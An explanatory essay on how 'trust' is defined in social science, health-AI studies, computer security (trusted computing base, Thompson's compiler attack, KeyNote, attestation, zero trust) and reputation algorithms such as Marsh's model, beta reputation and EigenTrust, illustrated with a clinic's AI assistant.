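# Why computing research has many notions of trust, and what this means for designing user trust in AI

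## What trust means, and why the word was already divided

In the social sciences, trust usually means one party's willingness to depend on another when something could go wrong. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers studied trust between people long before anyone asked whether users trust software. Computing researchers began using the word in the 1970s to discuss the security of machines. Since then they have applied it to software that rates strangers, online shops, automated equipment and artificial intelligence (AI), and its meaning has shifted with each use.

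Suppose a clinic puts an AI assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines, and a manager reports that "patients trust it". The manager may mean that the assistant passed a security review, so the clinic lets it read patients' records. The manager may instead mean that patients gave it high ratings, which the website displays as an average, that they believe its answers, or that they do what it says, such as waiting two days before calling a doctor. Any of these can be true without the others. An assistant that leaks no records can still get a dose wrong, and a patient who doubts the advice to wait may follow it anyway because the clinic has no earlier appointment.

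Real trials have to separate these meanings of trust. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a Boston primary care clinic described their complaint to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat over a video link, ready to stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. Patients rated the conversation and completed a questionnaire on their general attitudes to AI before and after it. Their attitudes improved. The researchers asked about trust separately, in a survey of the doctors and in interviews with patients. The absence of safety stops describes the chats, while the attitude scores describe the patients, so one can't be used to measure the other.

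The *trustor* is the party who trusts, here the patient. The *trustee* is whoever or whatever she trusts, which might be the assistant, the clinic that installed it or the company that built it. A question such as "Do you trust AI?" doesn't specify which. *Trustworthiness* consists of the qualities in the trustee that would warrant the trustor's *trust*. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as acting on an answer or handing the assistant a task, whatever the patient feels about it.

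### The model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman

Most psychological research on trust in AI draws on a model that three management scholars devised for people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and she is willing to be vulnerable, meaning to have something to lose, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. This willingness is an attitude, so a patient who is willing to act on an AI assistant's advice risks nothing until she acts on it.

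In the model, a trustor judges a trustee on three grounds. *Ability* means skill in a particular domain. The assistant may explain a medicine's leaflet well but be very bad at deciding who needs an ambulance, which is why Mayer and colleagues insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "to do what?" *Benevolence* is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good for reasons other than profit, as when a mentor helps a junior colleague without reward. *Integrity* means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Few patients would say that a company devoted to profit at all costs has integrity, even if it follows that principle consistently.

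All three grounds are the trustor's perceptions, and they can vary separately. Patients might find the assistant accurate and consistent, then notice that it keeps recommending scans the clinic sells. A perceived lack of any one ground can undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues did not claim that it always does, or specify how low one ground could fall before trust fails.

People also differ in their *propensity to trust*, a stable, general willingness to trust others that sets a trustor's starting level of trust before she knows anything about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter early, because she can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops. The results of trusting then affect her later judgements. For example, a patient who takes the assistant's advice and recovers will think better of its ability next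 time.

When deciding whether to act, the trustor compares her trust in the trustee with the risk she perceives in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. Perceived risk here covers everything except her opinion of the trustee, above all the stakes. So a patient whose trust in the assistant stays the same may take its advice on a mosquito bite but ignore it on chest pain. People can also act as though they trusted when something else has removed the risk. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. The Boston patients' participation is weak evidence of trust in AMIE, because a physician watched over the chat and the researchers offered them 25 dollars, later 50, to take part.

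Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can be a trustee at all. Mayer and colleagues (1995) confined their definition to an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives to act with volition. A farmer who plants crops does not trust the weather, they wrote; he takes a risk on it. Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust AI either. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that genuine trust requires a trustee with motives such as good will, which AI lacks, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI as a social agent even if the philosophers are right. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosophers could accept this as evidence of how people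 think and talk, and still maintain that AI cannot be genuinely trusted. But Mayer and colleagues' definition requires only *perceived* volition, so psychologists can study trust in AI as an attitude without first settling what AI is.

### From actual trustworthiness to behaviour

Everett and colleagues arrange these elements as a chain. Actual trustworthiness, meaning the system's real qualities, feeds perceived trustworthiness, the trustor's judgement of those qualities. That judgement leads to trust as an attitude, and the attitude leads to behaviour. Trust is also an attitude in Lee and See's much-cited definition for automation. When all goes well at the clinic, the assistant gives sound advice, and patients notice that it does, become willing to depend on it, and act on what it tells them. Everett and colleagues warn that this sequence is far from guaranteed, and research on health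 AI has found failures at each step.

Patients cannot see whether an answer is accurate, so they judge it from its fluent text. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) gave correct chatbot answers an average accuracy rating of 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628, a statistically significant but very small difference. Once the experimenters revealed which answers were right, correctness affected participants' perceptions more than anything else did, so they cared about correctness but had been bad at detecting it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

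People do respond to quality when someone describes it to them. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults, who were more likely to trust and choose a medical AI when the scenario described it as better performing, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, or certified. A patient on the clinic's website has no such description to read. Everett and colleagues point out that a badge can also lead people to trust a system that does not deserve it.

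A patient can judge the assistant competent and still be unwilling to depend on it. One reason is propensity. Survey respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tended to trust AI or to trust humans, regardless of the information or its source. Another reason is the suspicion that an algorithm overlooks what is particular to one's own case. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* summarises work by Longoni and colleagues, who proposed that this suspicion is part of why people prefer a doctor's advice. Mayer and colleagues might well class it as a judgement of ability, since the patient doubts that an algorithm that is good at medicine in general can handle their case. The step from judgement to attitude is also hard to observe, because common questionnaires mix items like "Is ChatGPT reliable?" with items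 like "Do you trust ChatGPT?". Everett and colleagues concede that separating the two may not be desirable.

Reliance without trust is easier to find. The poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had consulted a chatbot about health in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, and about one in five of these users gave trouble affording or getting care as a major reason. In KFF's *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*, 56% of AI users had little or no confidence that chatbots' health information is accurate. Because these were separate polls, they cannot show that the same people distrust chatbots and use them, but they make it plausible that convenience and need explain much of the use. Monthly use of AI for health information also rose from about 17% of US adults to 29% in two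 years, according to KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), but trust may not have risen with it.

Some gaps between attitude and behaviour are smaller than they first appear. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, prostate cancer patients trusted AI less than doctors, yet only four (3.7%) said they would refuse to consider an AI recommendation to keep monitoring the cancer instead of treating it. But the question was hypothetical, and the most common answer was to consider the recommendation and then consult a clinician or do some research.

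Trust can also fail to produce reliance for practical reasons. Doctors in the Boston trial returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them the doctor reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Those doctors could not rely on the transcript or summary during the appointment, even if they trusted AMIE.

### Sixty works and their definitions

Scholars disagreed about what trust means long before chatbots existed. In 1967 Giffin, who studied trust in speech communication, wrote that people had viewed it as "somewhat mystical and intangible". In 1975 Golembiewski and McConkie warned that the results of any two trust studies might not be comparable. In 1996 two management scholars, McKnight and Chervany, compared 60 books and articles in *The Meanings of Trust*, with 23 from psychology, 19 from sociology, economics and political science, and 18 from management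 and communication.

McKnight and Chervany first sorted the definitions by what kind of thing trust was. Some scholars treated it as structural, a product of institutions such as banking regulation. Others treated it as a disposition, part of the trustor's personality. Still others meant one party's trust in a specific other, which could be a belief, a feeling, an intention or a behaviour. Of the 60 works, 36 defined trust in more than one conceptual category, and the average was 1.9 categories. Thirty of the works tied trust to attributes of the trustee, and McKnight and Chervany sorted the 80 mentions of these into 16 groups. Benevolence or caring came up 14 times, competence and good intentions ten times each, and honesty seven times.

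The figures probably overstate how much definitions of trust varied. McKnight and Chervany picked works that other scholars cited or that took a view of their own, and left out many that had adopted someone else's definition, so their sample underrepresents agreement. Some of the 16 groups are also close in meaning. Mayer and colleagues had already argued that ten factors from one earlier list fit inside their three grounds. Even so, scholars needed more than one meaning for their own purposes in 36 of the 60 works.

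McKnight and Chervany gave two explanations for why trust has several meanings. One is that academic disciplines train people to see trust differently. Sociologists tend to see it as part of social structure, some psychologists as a personality trait, social psychologists as a relationship between people, and economists as a rational choice. The other is that different situations require different qualities in a trustee. A patient needs a competent doctor, and may not care much whether the doctor is motivated by kindness or money. But when there are several treatments and the doctor earns more from one of them, benevolence starts to matter. Likewise, the benevolence of the clinic's assistant matters when a patient asks whether to pay for a scan, but hardly matters when the question is about dosage.

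These explanations call for different remedies. Researchers can translate between disciplines, and McKnight and Chervany proposed six linked concepts, including beliefs, intentions and behaviour, to help them do so. But if situations really do differ, a single narrow definition would leave out real differences in what trust means. So McKnight and Chervany thought some of the proliferation "natural and proper", and advised individual researchers to broaden their view of trust while the field as a whole narrowed its own.

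The word "trust" already had these divisions when computing researchers borrowed it. Studies of health AI alone now define it in several ways, so their results cannot sensibly be averaged. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* treated trust as a belief and found that 43.9% of some 13,500 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treated trust as accepting a chatbot's advice and found that community health workers who used one version of the bot "trusted" 90.5% of its correct advice on the clearer tasks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) adapted a consumer-trust scale by McKnight and others and combined beliefs and intentions in a single score.

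In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that software engineering articles rarely define trust, and that research on AI assistants tends to equate it with the likelihood that a programmer accepts generated code. But a programmer may accept code because of a deadline rather than because they trust it.

Sousa, Cravino and Martins, who study users' trust in AI, criticize researchers for defining trust in different ways, building too many models that each fit one context, and concentrating on a user's first encounter with a system. They think all three habits weaken attempts to design AI systems for user trust.

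## Security research from the 1970s: trusted parts are those that can do harm

Computer security gave computing its first technical meaning of "trusted", and that meaning has little to do with how users feel. By the late 1960s the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one large computer, so its software had to keep their files apart. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) reports that teams of friendly attackers tested whether commercial systems could do this, and broke into every system they tried. Until more secure systems existed, only people with clearance for everything on a machine could use it.

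Walker, who worked at the Defense Department, defined a trusted operating system as one with enough hardware and software safeguards to process several levels of classified information at once. The trustor here is the department, which relies on the system to protect its secrets, while the users are mostly a source of risk.

### Trusted subjects and the trusted computing base

In 1973 Bell and LaPadula proposed a model of how such a machine should behave. *Multilevel Security* (Anderson, 2008) explains its two basic rules. A running program may not read data above its own level or write data to a lower level. The rule on writing guards against Trojan horses, which are useful-looking programs with a hidden function. If an officer cleared for Secret unknowingly ran one, it could read her Secret files but could not copy them into an Unclassified file for a spy to collect.

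Without exceptions, the rules would also stop legitimate work. An intelligence analyst who edits a Top Secret report down to a Secret version has to move information downwards. The model therefore allows for *trusted subjects*, which are exempt from the rules. Anderson's example is a trusted word processor that helps the analyst remove the sensitive passages. Her employer depends on the program not to leak Top Secret material. It would remain a trusted subject even if the analyst, who is its user, thought it was terrible.

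The Department of Defense (1985) applied the idea to whole machines in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The *trusted computing base* is all the protection mechanisms in a computer, "the combination of which is responsible for enforcing a security policy". A security policy is the rules about who may do what with which information. If the base works, the policy holds even when software outside the base is buggy or hostile.

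The security kernel, at the centre of the base, checks attempts by people and programs to reach files. Walker listed three requirements: the kernel must check every attempt, no other software may be able to alter it, and it must do its job correctly and nothing else. Engineers have to prove that the kernel is correct, so they keep it as small as possible. For its higher ratings, the Department of Defense required designers to make the base less complex and to leave out anything not critical to protection. However, Anderson reports that engineers often struggle to make the base much smaller than the whole core of the operating system.

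The Orange Book does give ordinary users one kind of help, the *trusted path*, which lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted computing base. Other software must not be able to imitate this path, so it protects someone who is about to type a password into what could be a fake login screen. Even for this mechanism, the Orange Book sets no requirement for what the user should believe about it.

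### Trusted but not trustworthy

Security engineers needed a separate word for parts that deserve to be relied on. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) uses definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is "trusted but not trustworthy".

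Engineers can use a list of trusted parts to decide where to look for dangerous faults, and they hope to conclude after looking that those parts are trustworthy. If one word meant both "trusted" and "trustworthy", people could mistake a list of parts to check for a list of parts already checked.

Which parts are trusted depends on the policy. Lampson's *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* compares security to legality. An action can be legal in Britain and illegal in the US, and likewise a system is secure only relative to a policy. Suppose the only policy at the clinic with the AI assistant is to keep patients' records private. The software that calculates doses may then fall outside the trusted computing base, although a patient could die if it fails. If the clinic adds a policy that doses must be correct, the same software becomes trusted, even though neither the software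 nor patients' opinion of it has changed.

The security term "trustworthy" is close to actual trustworthiness in the model by Mayer and colleagues. The model has no equivalent for "trusted". In security, a component is trusted if someone will suffer when it fails, whether or not anyone judges it trustworthy or is willing to rely on it.

### Thompson's compiler

People can depend on a component without knowing it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) with an attack that uses a *compiler*, a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. He built up the attack in three stages.

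He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also contain and reproduce any amount of extra material.

Next he showed that a compiler can retain something its source no longer contains. The C compiler is itself written in C. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes in the compiler's source that the symbol stands for character number 11, then compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself, because the newly compiled compiler already translates the symbol to 11. Each later version gets the number from the compiler used to compile it.

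In the last stage Thompson used this inheritance for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another: whenever the compiler translated itself, it inserted both changes again. He could then compile once, install the result and remove both changes from the source. The login program would still accept his password, though neither program's source would show why.

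Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The trustor is anyone who uses the machine, and the trustee is a programmer they have probably never heard of. Four years earlier, Walker had listed the compiler as a moderate risk and recommended rigorous testing, but ordinary tests would be unlikely to include Thompson's password.

The moral is a little too strong, because there is a partial defence called diverse double-compiling. *Attributes and Dimensions of Trust in Secure Systems* (Bradbury, Prince and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one. The independent compiler may have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same Trojan horse. The method fails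 when compilers give varying output for the same source, and some less common languages have few compilers to choose from.

### Trust as permission

In the 1990s the internet connected organisations that had no common authority to decide who could use what. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy responded in 1996 with PolicyMaker, and Blaze and others followed it with KeyNote in 1999. They called the approach *trust management*. Its parties are cryptographic keys, which can sign statements in a way that others can verify. A record server at the clinic might have to decide on a request from the AI assistant, given these three statements:

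- **Policy**, set by the clinic's administrator: the records office's key may authorise the reading of any record.
- **Credential**, signed by the records office: the assistant's key may read appointment times.
- **Request**, signed by the assistant: read the appointment times of patient 212.

KeyNote checks whether a chain of approvals connects the request to the policy. The assistant approved the request by signing it with its key. The records office's credential names that key and covers appointment times, so the request also counts as approved by the records office. The policy accepts the office's approval, so the server grants permission. If the assistant had asked for prescriptions, which the credential doesn't cover, the server would have refused even though every signature was genuine.

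KeyNote can also return graded answers, such as "refuse", "permit but log" and "permit". The result of a chain is its lowest answer, and if there are several chains, KeyNote returns the highest result.

This procedure doesn't estimate whether the assistant is accurate or honest. The clinic trusts a key in the sense that it has authorised it. The administrator and whoever signed for the records office took part, but patient 212 had no say. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, observes that the early papers didn't need to define trust, because they offered new mechanisms for access control but no new reasons for granting access. Later researchers took the name "trust management" literally and supplied their own ideas of trust, including numerical weights like those now used in reputation scores. Feigenbaum, who helped create trust management, described the term as "incredibly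 vague and provocative".

### Roots of trust, privileged code and zero trust

An industry alliance founded in 1999, later renamed the Trusted Computing Group, wanted one computer to be able to check another. Its design starts from *roots of trust*, components that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour. A common one is a security chip. As the computer starts, it takes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each program before running it, and the chip combines the hashes in a register:

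new value = hash(old value, hash of the program)

A change to any program changes the final value. In a process called *attestation*, the chip can sign this value and send it to, say, a bank's server, which compares it with the value it expects. The bank trusts the chip and therefore its manufacturer, while the laptop's owner is the one being checked. Bradbury and colleagues warn that organisations can use such checks to stop people from running legitimate software on their own devices.

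Attestation establishes which software is running, but even the expected software may still have many vulnerabilities. Gollmann objects that the Trusted Computing Group's glossary moved from trusted components to the "trustworthiness" of the whole platform, losing the older distinction. Bradbury and colleagues point out that evidence about a root of trust, such as the chip, has to come from outside the system that depends on it.

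The programming platforms Java and .NET introduced another use of "trusted". They can grant privileges to pieces of code instead of to the person running them. Programmers call code with many privileges "trusted", and code confined to a restricted area, or sandbox, "untrusted". Before a sensitive operation, the platform checks the chain of calls that led to it, so that untrusted code can't gain privileges by calling trusted code. Whoever configures the platform decides which code to trust, and the user may never know. As Gollmann notes, privileged code fits the original definition because a flaw in it can do serious damage. However, the term "trusted code" suggests that somebody has found the code to be safe.

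Even a "zero trust" system has trusted components in the 1985 sense. Older company networks often gave anyone already inside them easy access. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2020, describes an approach in which a request gets no extra access for coming from inside the network. When a nurse opens a record at her desk in the clinic, software checks her identity, her device and the policy, just as it would if she were at home. But the clinic still depends on the service that confirms identities and on the software that applies the policy, and an attacker who took control of either could open the records.

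The nurse might also take the checks as a sign that her employer doubts her. Gollmann raised this problem in 2006, before zero trust became popular. He wrote that partners in a research project give each other access only to the files the project needs, and that they set these limits because of what the work requires. When access is described in terms of trust, people can take an ordinary restriction as an insult.

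### Should security give up the word?

Harbison's *Trusting in Computer Systems* (1997) had already argued that most uses of "trust" in the field were statements about trustworthiness. He saw trust as a substitute for knowledge rather than a result of it, and as relative to somebody's point of view. His example is the "trusted third party", such as a company that confirms which key belongs to which bank. Many people trust it, for many different things, and some may not realise what they are trusting it for. Calling the company "trusted" without saying by whom and for what hides the risk each of them takes.

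Harbison blamed the Orange Book for treating trust as the result of knowledge. Gollmann, by contrast, reads the early usage as meaning that people had to take trusted components *on trust*, while evidence made a component trustworthy. The Orange Book supports both readings. Its trusted computing base consists of parts that can do damage, whatever anyone knows about them. But its glossary reserves the term "trusted computer system" for a system with sufficient safeguards, which is a favourable verdict. So Gollmann probably makes the usage of the 1980s sound more consistent than it was, since the confusion he finds in the Trusted Computing Group's glossary was already in the Orange Book.

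Gollmann would rather drop the word "trust" from security, because security needs precision and the word has too many meanings. He argues that a trusted computing base requires trust but does not guarantee it, and that trust management manages access. He accepts that a new field may need a placeholder term while researchers work out what they are studying, but thinks they should eventually replace it with a more exact one.

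He also concedes the best reply to his argument, that a local meaning does no immediate harm if everyone in the field knows it. Anderson, for example, knows that a company may call a system "trusted" because the company can insure it, or because nobody will get fired if someone hacks it. He therefore states his own definition and uses "insured" or "approved" for those other meanings, so an engineer reading his book is unlikely to misunderstand him.

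The reply is weaker when people outside the field encounter the word. Gollmann worried mainly that the general public would understand "trusted" in its ordinary sense. He offered no survey or experiment to show that anyone had been misled, but the vocabulary has spread beyond security research. Bradbury and colleagues note that a 2014 European regulation on "trust services" never defines trust, and in 2019 European guidelines brought "trustworthy AI" to a much larger audience.

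Bradbury and colleagues tried to repair the vocabulary instead of abandoning it. They use "trustiness" for a measure of how well a trustee is likely to meet the trustor's expectations, and "trustworthiness" for a measure of the trustor's uncertainty about that. They compare the two to the mean and variance of a statistical distribution. A trustor labels a trustee "trusted" or "trustworthy" when the relevant measure is high enough. In their example, a bus that comes on time but may drive along the pavement is trusted but untrustworthy.

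This probably makes matters worse. In their scheme, a system that reliably misbehaves counts as distrusted but trustworthy, a classification neither Anderson nor a bus passenger would accept. Taken literally, their definitions even make an entity trustworthy when uncertainty about it is *high*, though they presumably meant low. The scheme also makes trustworthiness an opinion about a component, whereas security engineers had used the word for a quality of the component itself.

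Their advice to say what a system is trusted *for* is much more useful. They list seven attributes to assess separately, including identity, behaviour and whether the system stays within its limits. When they applied the list to a network in which small devices pass computing tasks to more powerful ones, three of the nine entries were based only on assumption, which simply calling the system "trusted" would have concealed. For instance, nobody had gathered evidence on whether the powerful machines ran the expected software.

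### What this means for user trust

Security engineers usually try to reduce how much a system has to take on trust. Bradbury and colleagues describe the goal as minimizing the set of entities that need implicit trust. Product designers, by contrast, often want users to be more willing to depend on the product. Security and product teams told to "increase trust in the assistant" can therefore pursue different goals.

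At the clinic, a designer might respond by letting the assistant read each patient's full record, since patients may be more willing to follow advice that fits their history. A security engineer would say this makes the assistant a trusted component, because a fault in it could now expose every record it can open. She would rather remove the access, or have a small, separate program release one item at a time. The assistant would then be safer, but it would keep asking patients for information the clinic already has.

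The two aims don't always conflict, since some patients may be more willing to use an assistant that cannot see their records. Gollmann doubted that advanced access controls would have much direct effect on users' confidence, because people come to trust complicated technology through experience rather than understanding. He gave no data for this. In the survey by Bracic and colleagues, people were more likely to trust a medical AI described as certified, so news of a check may influence patients who will never see the mechanism behind it. The clinic would have to ask its patients whether news of restricted access would do the same. Its manager could at least tell the engineers which records a faulty assistant must not be able to expose, and tell the designers which advice patients should be willing to follow.

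## Trust as a number: computed scores from 1994 to today's AI agents

A security engineer at the clinic can list and inspect the parts her system depends on, but she can't inspect a stranger's computer over the internet. In the 1990s, people and programs began dealing with many strangers online, and researchers looked for ways to calculate, mostly from past behaviour, how far to depend on each one. They call this *computational trust*, and they call their algorithms "trust models", a term psychologists also use for theories like the one by Mayer and colleagues.

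*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) explains why ordinary security wasn't enough. Access controls protect the owner of a file from outsiders, but they don't protect a shopper from a seller who describes the goods falsely, because the seller doesn't have to break into anything. The remedy, which Jøsang calls "soft security", is for members of a community to report on each other's conduct. Software can then turn the reports into scores.

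### Marsh's formula and its threshold

The earliest of the well-known models came from a doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994). Marsh wanted independent programs, or agents, to decide whether to cooperate with one another. He chose simple arithmetic because he "would prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise".

An agent in his model has a *basic trust*, much like the propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' theory. It also has a *general trust* in each agent it knows, from −1 (complete distrust) to just under +1. Marsh excluded +1 because he thought trust involves weighing evidence, which someone who trusts blindly doesn't do. Finally, *situational trust* is trust in a particular agent for a particular task. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. He calculated it like this:

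situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the task matters to it at the moment. The agent cooperates if the result is above a threshold:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

In Marsh's example, two agents each have to move a piece of furniture that is too heavy to move alone. The first agent puts the utility at 0.8 and the importance at 0.5, and its trust in the other has averaged 0.63, so its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252. It puts the risk of damage at 0.4 and the other's competence at 0.7, which gives a threshold of 0.4 ÷ (0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5 = 0.1504. The agent cooperates because its situational trust is above the threshold.

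In a second case, the agent's average trust is only 0.25, and the job's importance is higher, at 0.85. Situational trust falls to 0.17. With risk at 0.3 and competence at 0.8, this is below the threshold of 0.243, so the agent refuses. If the furniture has to be moved anyway, Marsh suggests safety nets, such as carrying each piece a little way in turn.

The second agent refuses because it has less trust than the first. Marsh attributes its higher threshold to the greater importance of the job, but importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it can't affect the decision. Without it, the first agent compares 0.504 with 0.301 and still cooperates, and the second compares 0.2 with 0.286 and still refuses. In Marsh's version for urgent jobs, importance lowers the threshold and does affect the decision.

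Marsh himself found other oddities. An agent that distrusts another and expects to lose from the task can end up with high situational trust, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. If distrust exactly cancels competence, the cooperation threshold becomes infinite. If distrust is greater still, the threshold turns negative and almost anyone passes. Marsh called this last result nonsensical and considered removing trust from the threshold formula.

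Obtaining the numbers is a harder problem. Marsh simply assigned the utilities and risks in his examples. In his simulations, an agent raised or lowered its trust by a percentage after each encounter, but he considered this unsatisfactory in the long run. Like Marsh's design, the model Mayer and colleagues proposed a year later has a trustor compare trust with perceived risk before acting, but it uses no arithmetic.

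### Beta reputation: counting good and bad encounters

A website can count complaints more easily than it can estimate utility. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a score from two counts, the number of good encounters, *r*, and the number of bad ones, *s*:

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

A seller with eight good sales and two bad ones scores 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, because the formula in effect starts everyone off with one imaginary good sale and one imaginary bad one. A seller with no history scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and a seller with a single good sale scores 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, instead of a perfect 1.

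The score is the average of a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each long-run rate of good sales is, given the record so far. A seller with two good sales and no bad ones also scores 0.75, but her curve is much wider (its standard deviation is 0.19, against 0.12 for the seller with ten sales). Users can't see this difference if a site displays only the score.

Jøsang and Ismail offer several refinements. One gives old feedback less weight over time, since people change. Suppose each sale counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The seller's score drops from 0.75 to 0.66 if her two bad sales were her most recent, and rises to 0.79 if they were her earliest.

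Another refinement discounts feedback according to the reputation of the person giving it. If a reviewer has received eight good ratings and two bad ones, and reports eight good and two bad encounters with a seller, that report counts as two good encounters and half a bad one. A report from a reviewer with no reputation adds nothing, so inventing reviewers is less useful.

These measures would not stop every fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The system can also give more weight to feedback on expensive sales, which makes it harder to build a reputation on cheap ones. But the score is a prediction that a seller will keep behaving as before, so it can still mislead buyers when a fraudster behaves well at first in order to cheat later.

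### EigenTrust: weighting each rating by the rater's score

File-sharing networks had no company in charge, and members could change their names at will. Malicious members answered searches with broken or altered decoy files. Under the beta score, such a member could drop a name that scored 0.3 and return under a new one that scored 0.5. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted newcomers to gain no advantage from being new.

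In EigenTrust each member, or peer, subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer and turns negative results into zero. It then divides by the total so that its ratings add up to 1. This normalisation prevents a peer from giving its friends unlimited scores. Take a network of three:

- Peer A has had eight good files and two bad ones from B, and three good and one bad from C. The net results are 6 and 2, so A rates B at 0.75 and C at 0.25.
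- Peer B has had equally good results from both others, and rates each at 0.5.
- Peer C has had good files from A but mostly bad ones from B. It rates A at 1 and B at 0.

C would also give 0 to a peer it had never met, so the ratings don't distinguish a cheat from a stranger.

The algorithm now combines these opinions, giving more weight to peers that have high scores themselves. It also reserves a share, *a*, for pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers. In each round, a peer's new score is:

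(1 − a) × (sum of each rater's score × its rating of the peer) + a × the peer's share of pre-trust

Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer and *a* is 0.2. The scores then develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.360 | 0.168 |
| Final | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.216 |

In round 2, for instance, A gets 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.2 = 0.6. After enough rounds the scores stop changing. This stable list of scores is called an eigenvector, which gives the algorithm its name. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

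The final scores always add up to 1, so they only rank the peers. B's 0.294 doesn't mean that 29% of its files are good. In a network of 1,000 peers, the average score would be 0.001.

The pre-trusted share is there to counter groups whose members rate each other highly to keep their scores up. Suppose B and C send A only broken files and give each other full marks. If all three start with equal scores and nobody is pre-trusted, B and C can keep their combined two-thirds forever by passing it back and forth. With *a* at 0.2, they lose a fifth of what remains each round until almost nothing is left.

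The gang does better if B sends A good files, so that A rates only B, while B and C still rate only each other. B then scores 0.444, C 0.356 and A 0.2. C now outranks A, the only pre-trusted peer, without having sent it any files. A larger network would usually dilute this effect, but the weakness comes from Kamvar and colleagues' assumption that peers who provide honest files will also be honest about other peers. Jøsang distinguishes *functional trust* in someone to do a job from *referral trust* in someone to recommend others for it. For example, someone might trust a mechanic to repair a car but not to recommend another mechanic.

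In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of peers belonged to a malicious group. It needed no central server, because several other peers calculated each peer's score and settled disagreements by majority vote. But Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to the malicious group. Pre-trusted peers are therefore trusted components in the security engineer's sense, and somebody has to choose them before the calculation begins.

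### Why there are so many models

Artz and Gil's 2007 survey of trust in computer science and the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by programs, quotes three definitions. The first defines trust as an agent's subjective expectation about another's future behaviour, based on the history of their encounters. This suits a model that counts past sales. The second, by Grandison and Sloman, defines trust as a firm belief that an entity is competent to act dependably, securely and reliably in a specified context. This belief doesn't require any history, so a certificate could justify it. The third, by Olmedilla and others, defines trust as a *measurable* belief that a party will behave dependably for a given period and in relation to a given service.

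All three concern beliefs about the trustee, and none includes the willingness to be vulnerable that is central to Mayer and colleagues' definition. A computer scientist and a psychologist who both say they have measured trust may therefore have measured different steps in the chain from judgement to behaviour.

Artz and Gil also sorted the research into four families. Policy-based work, such as PolicyMaker and KeyNote, uses credentials and rules to decide who gets access. Reputation-based work, such as the beta system and EigenTrust, uses past behaviour. General models are attempts to describe what trust consists of, which was Marsh's aim. The last family concerns whether to trust a piece of information, such as a web page, which is a separate problem from judging its source because an honest source can still be wrong.

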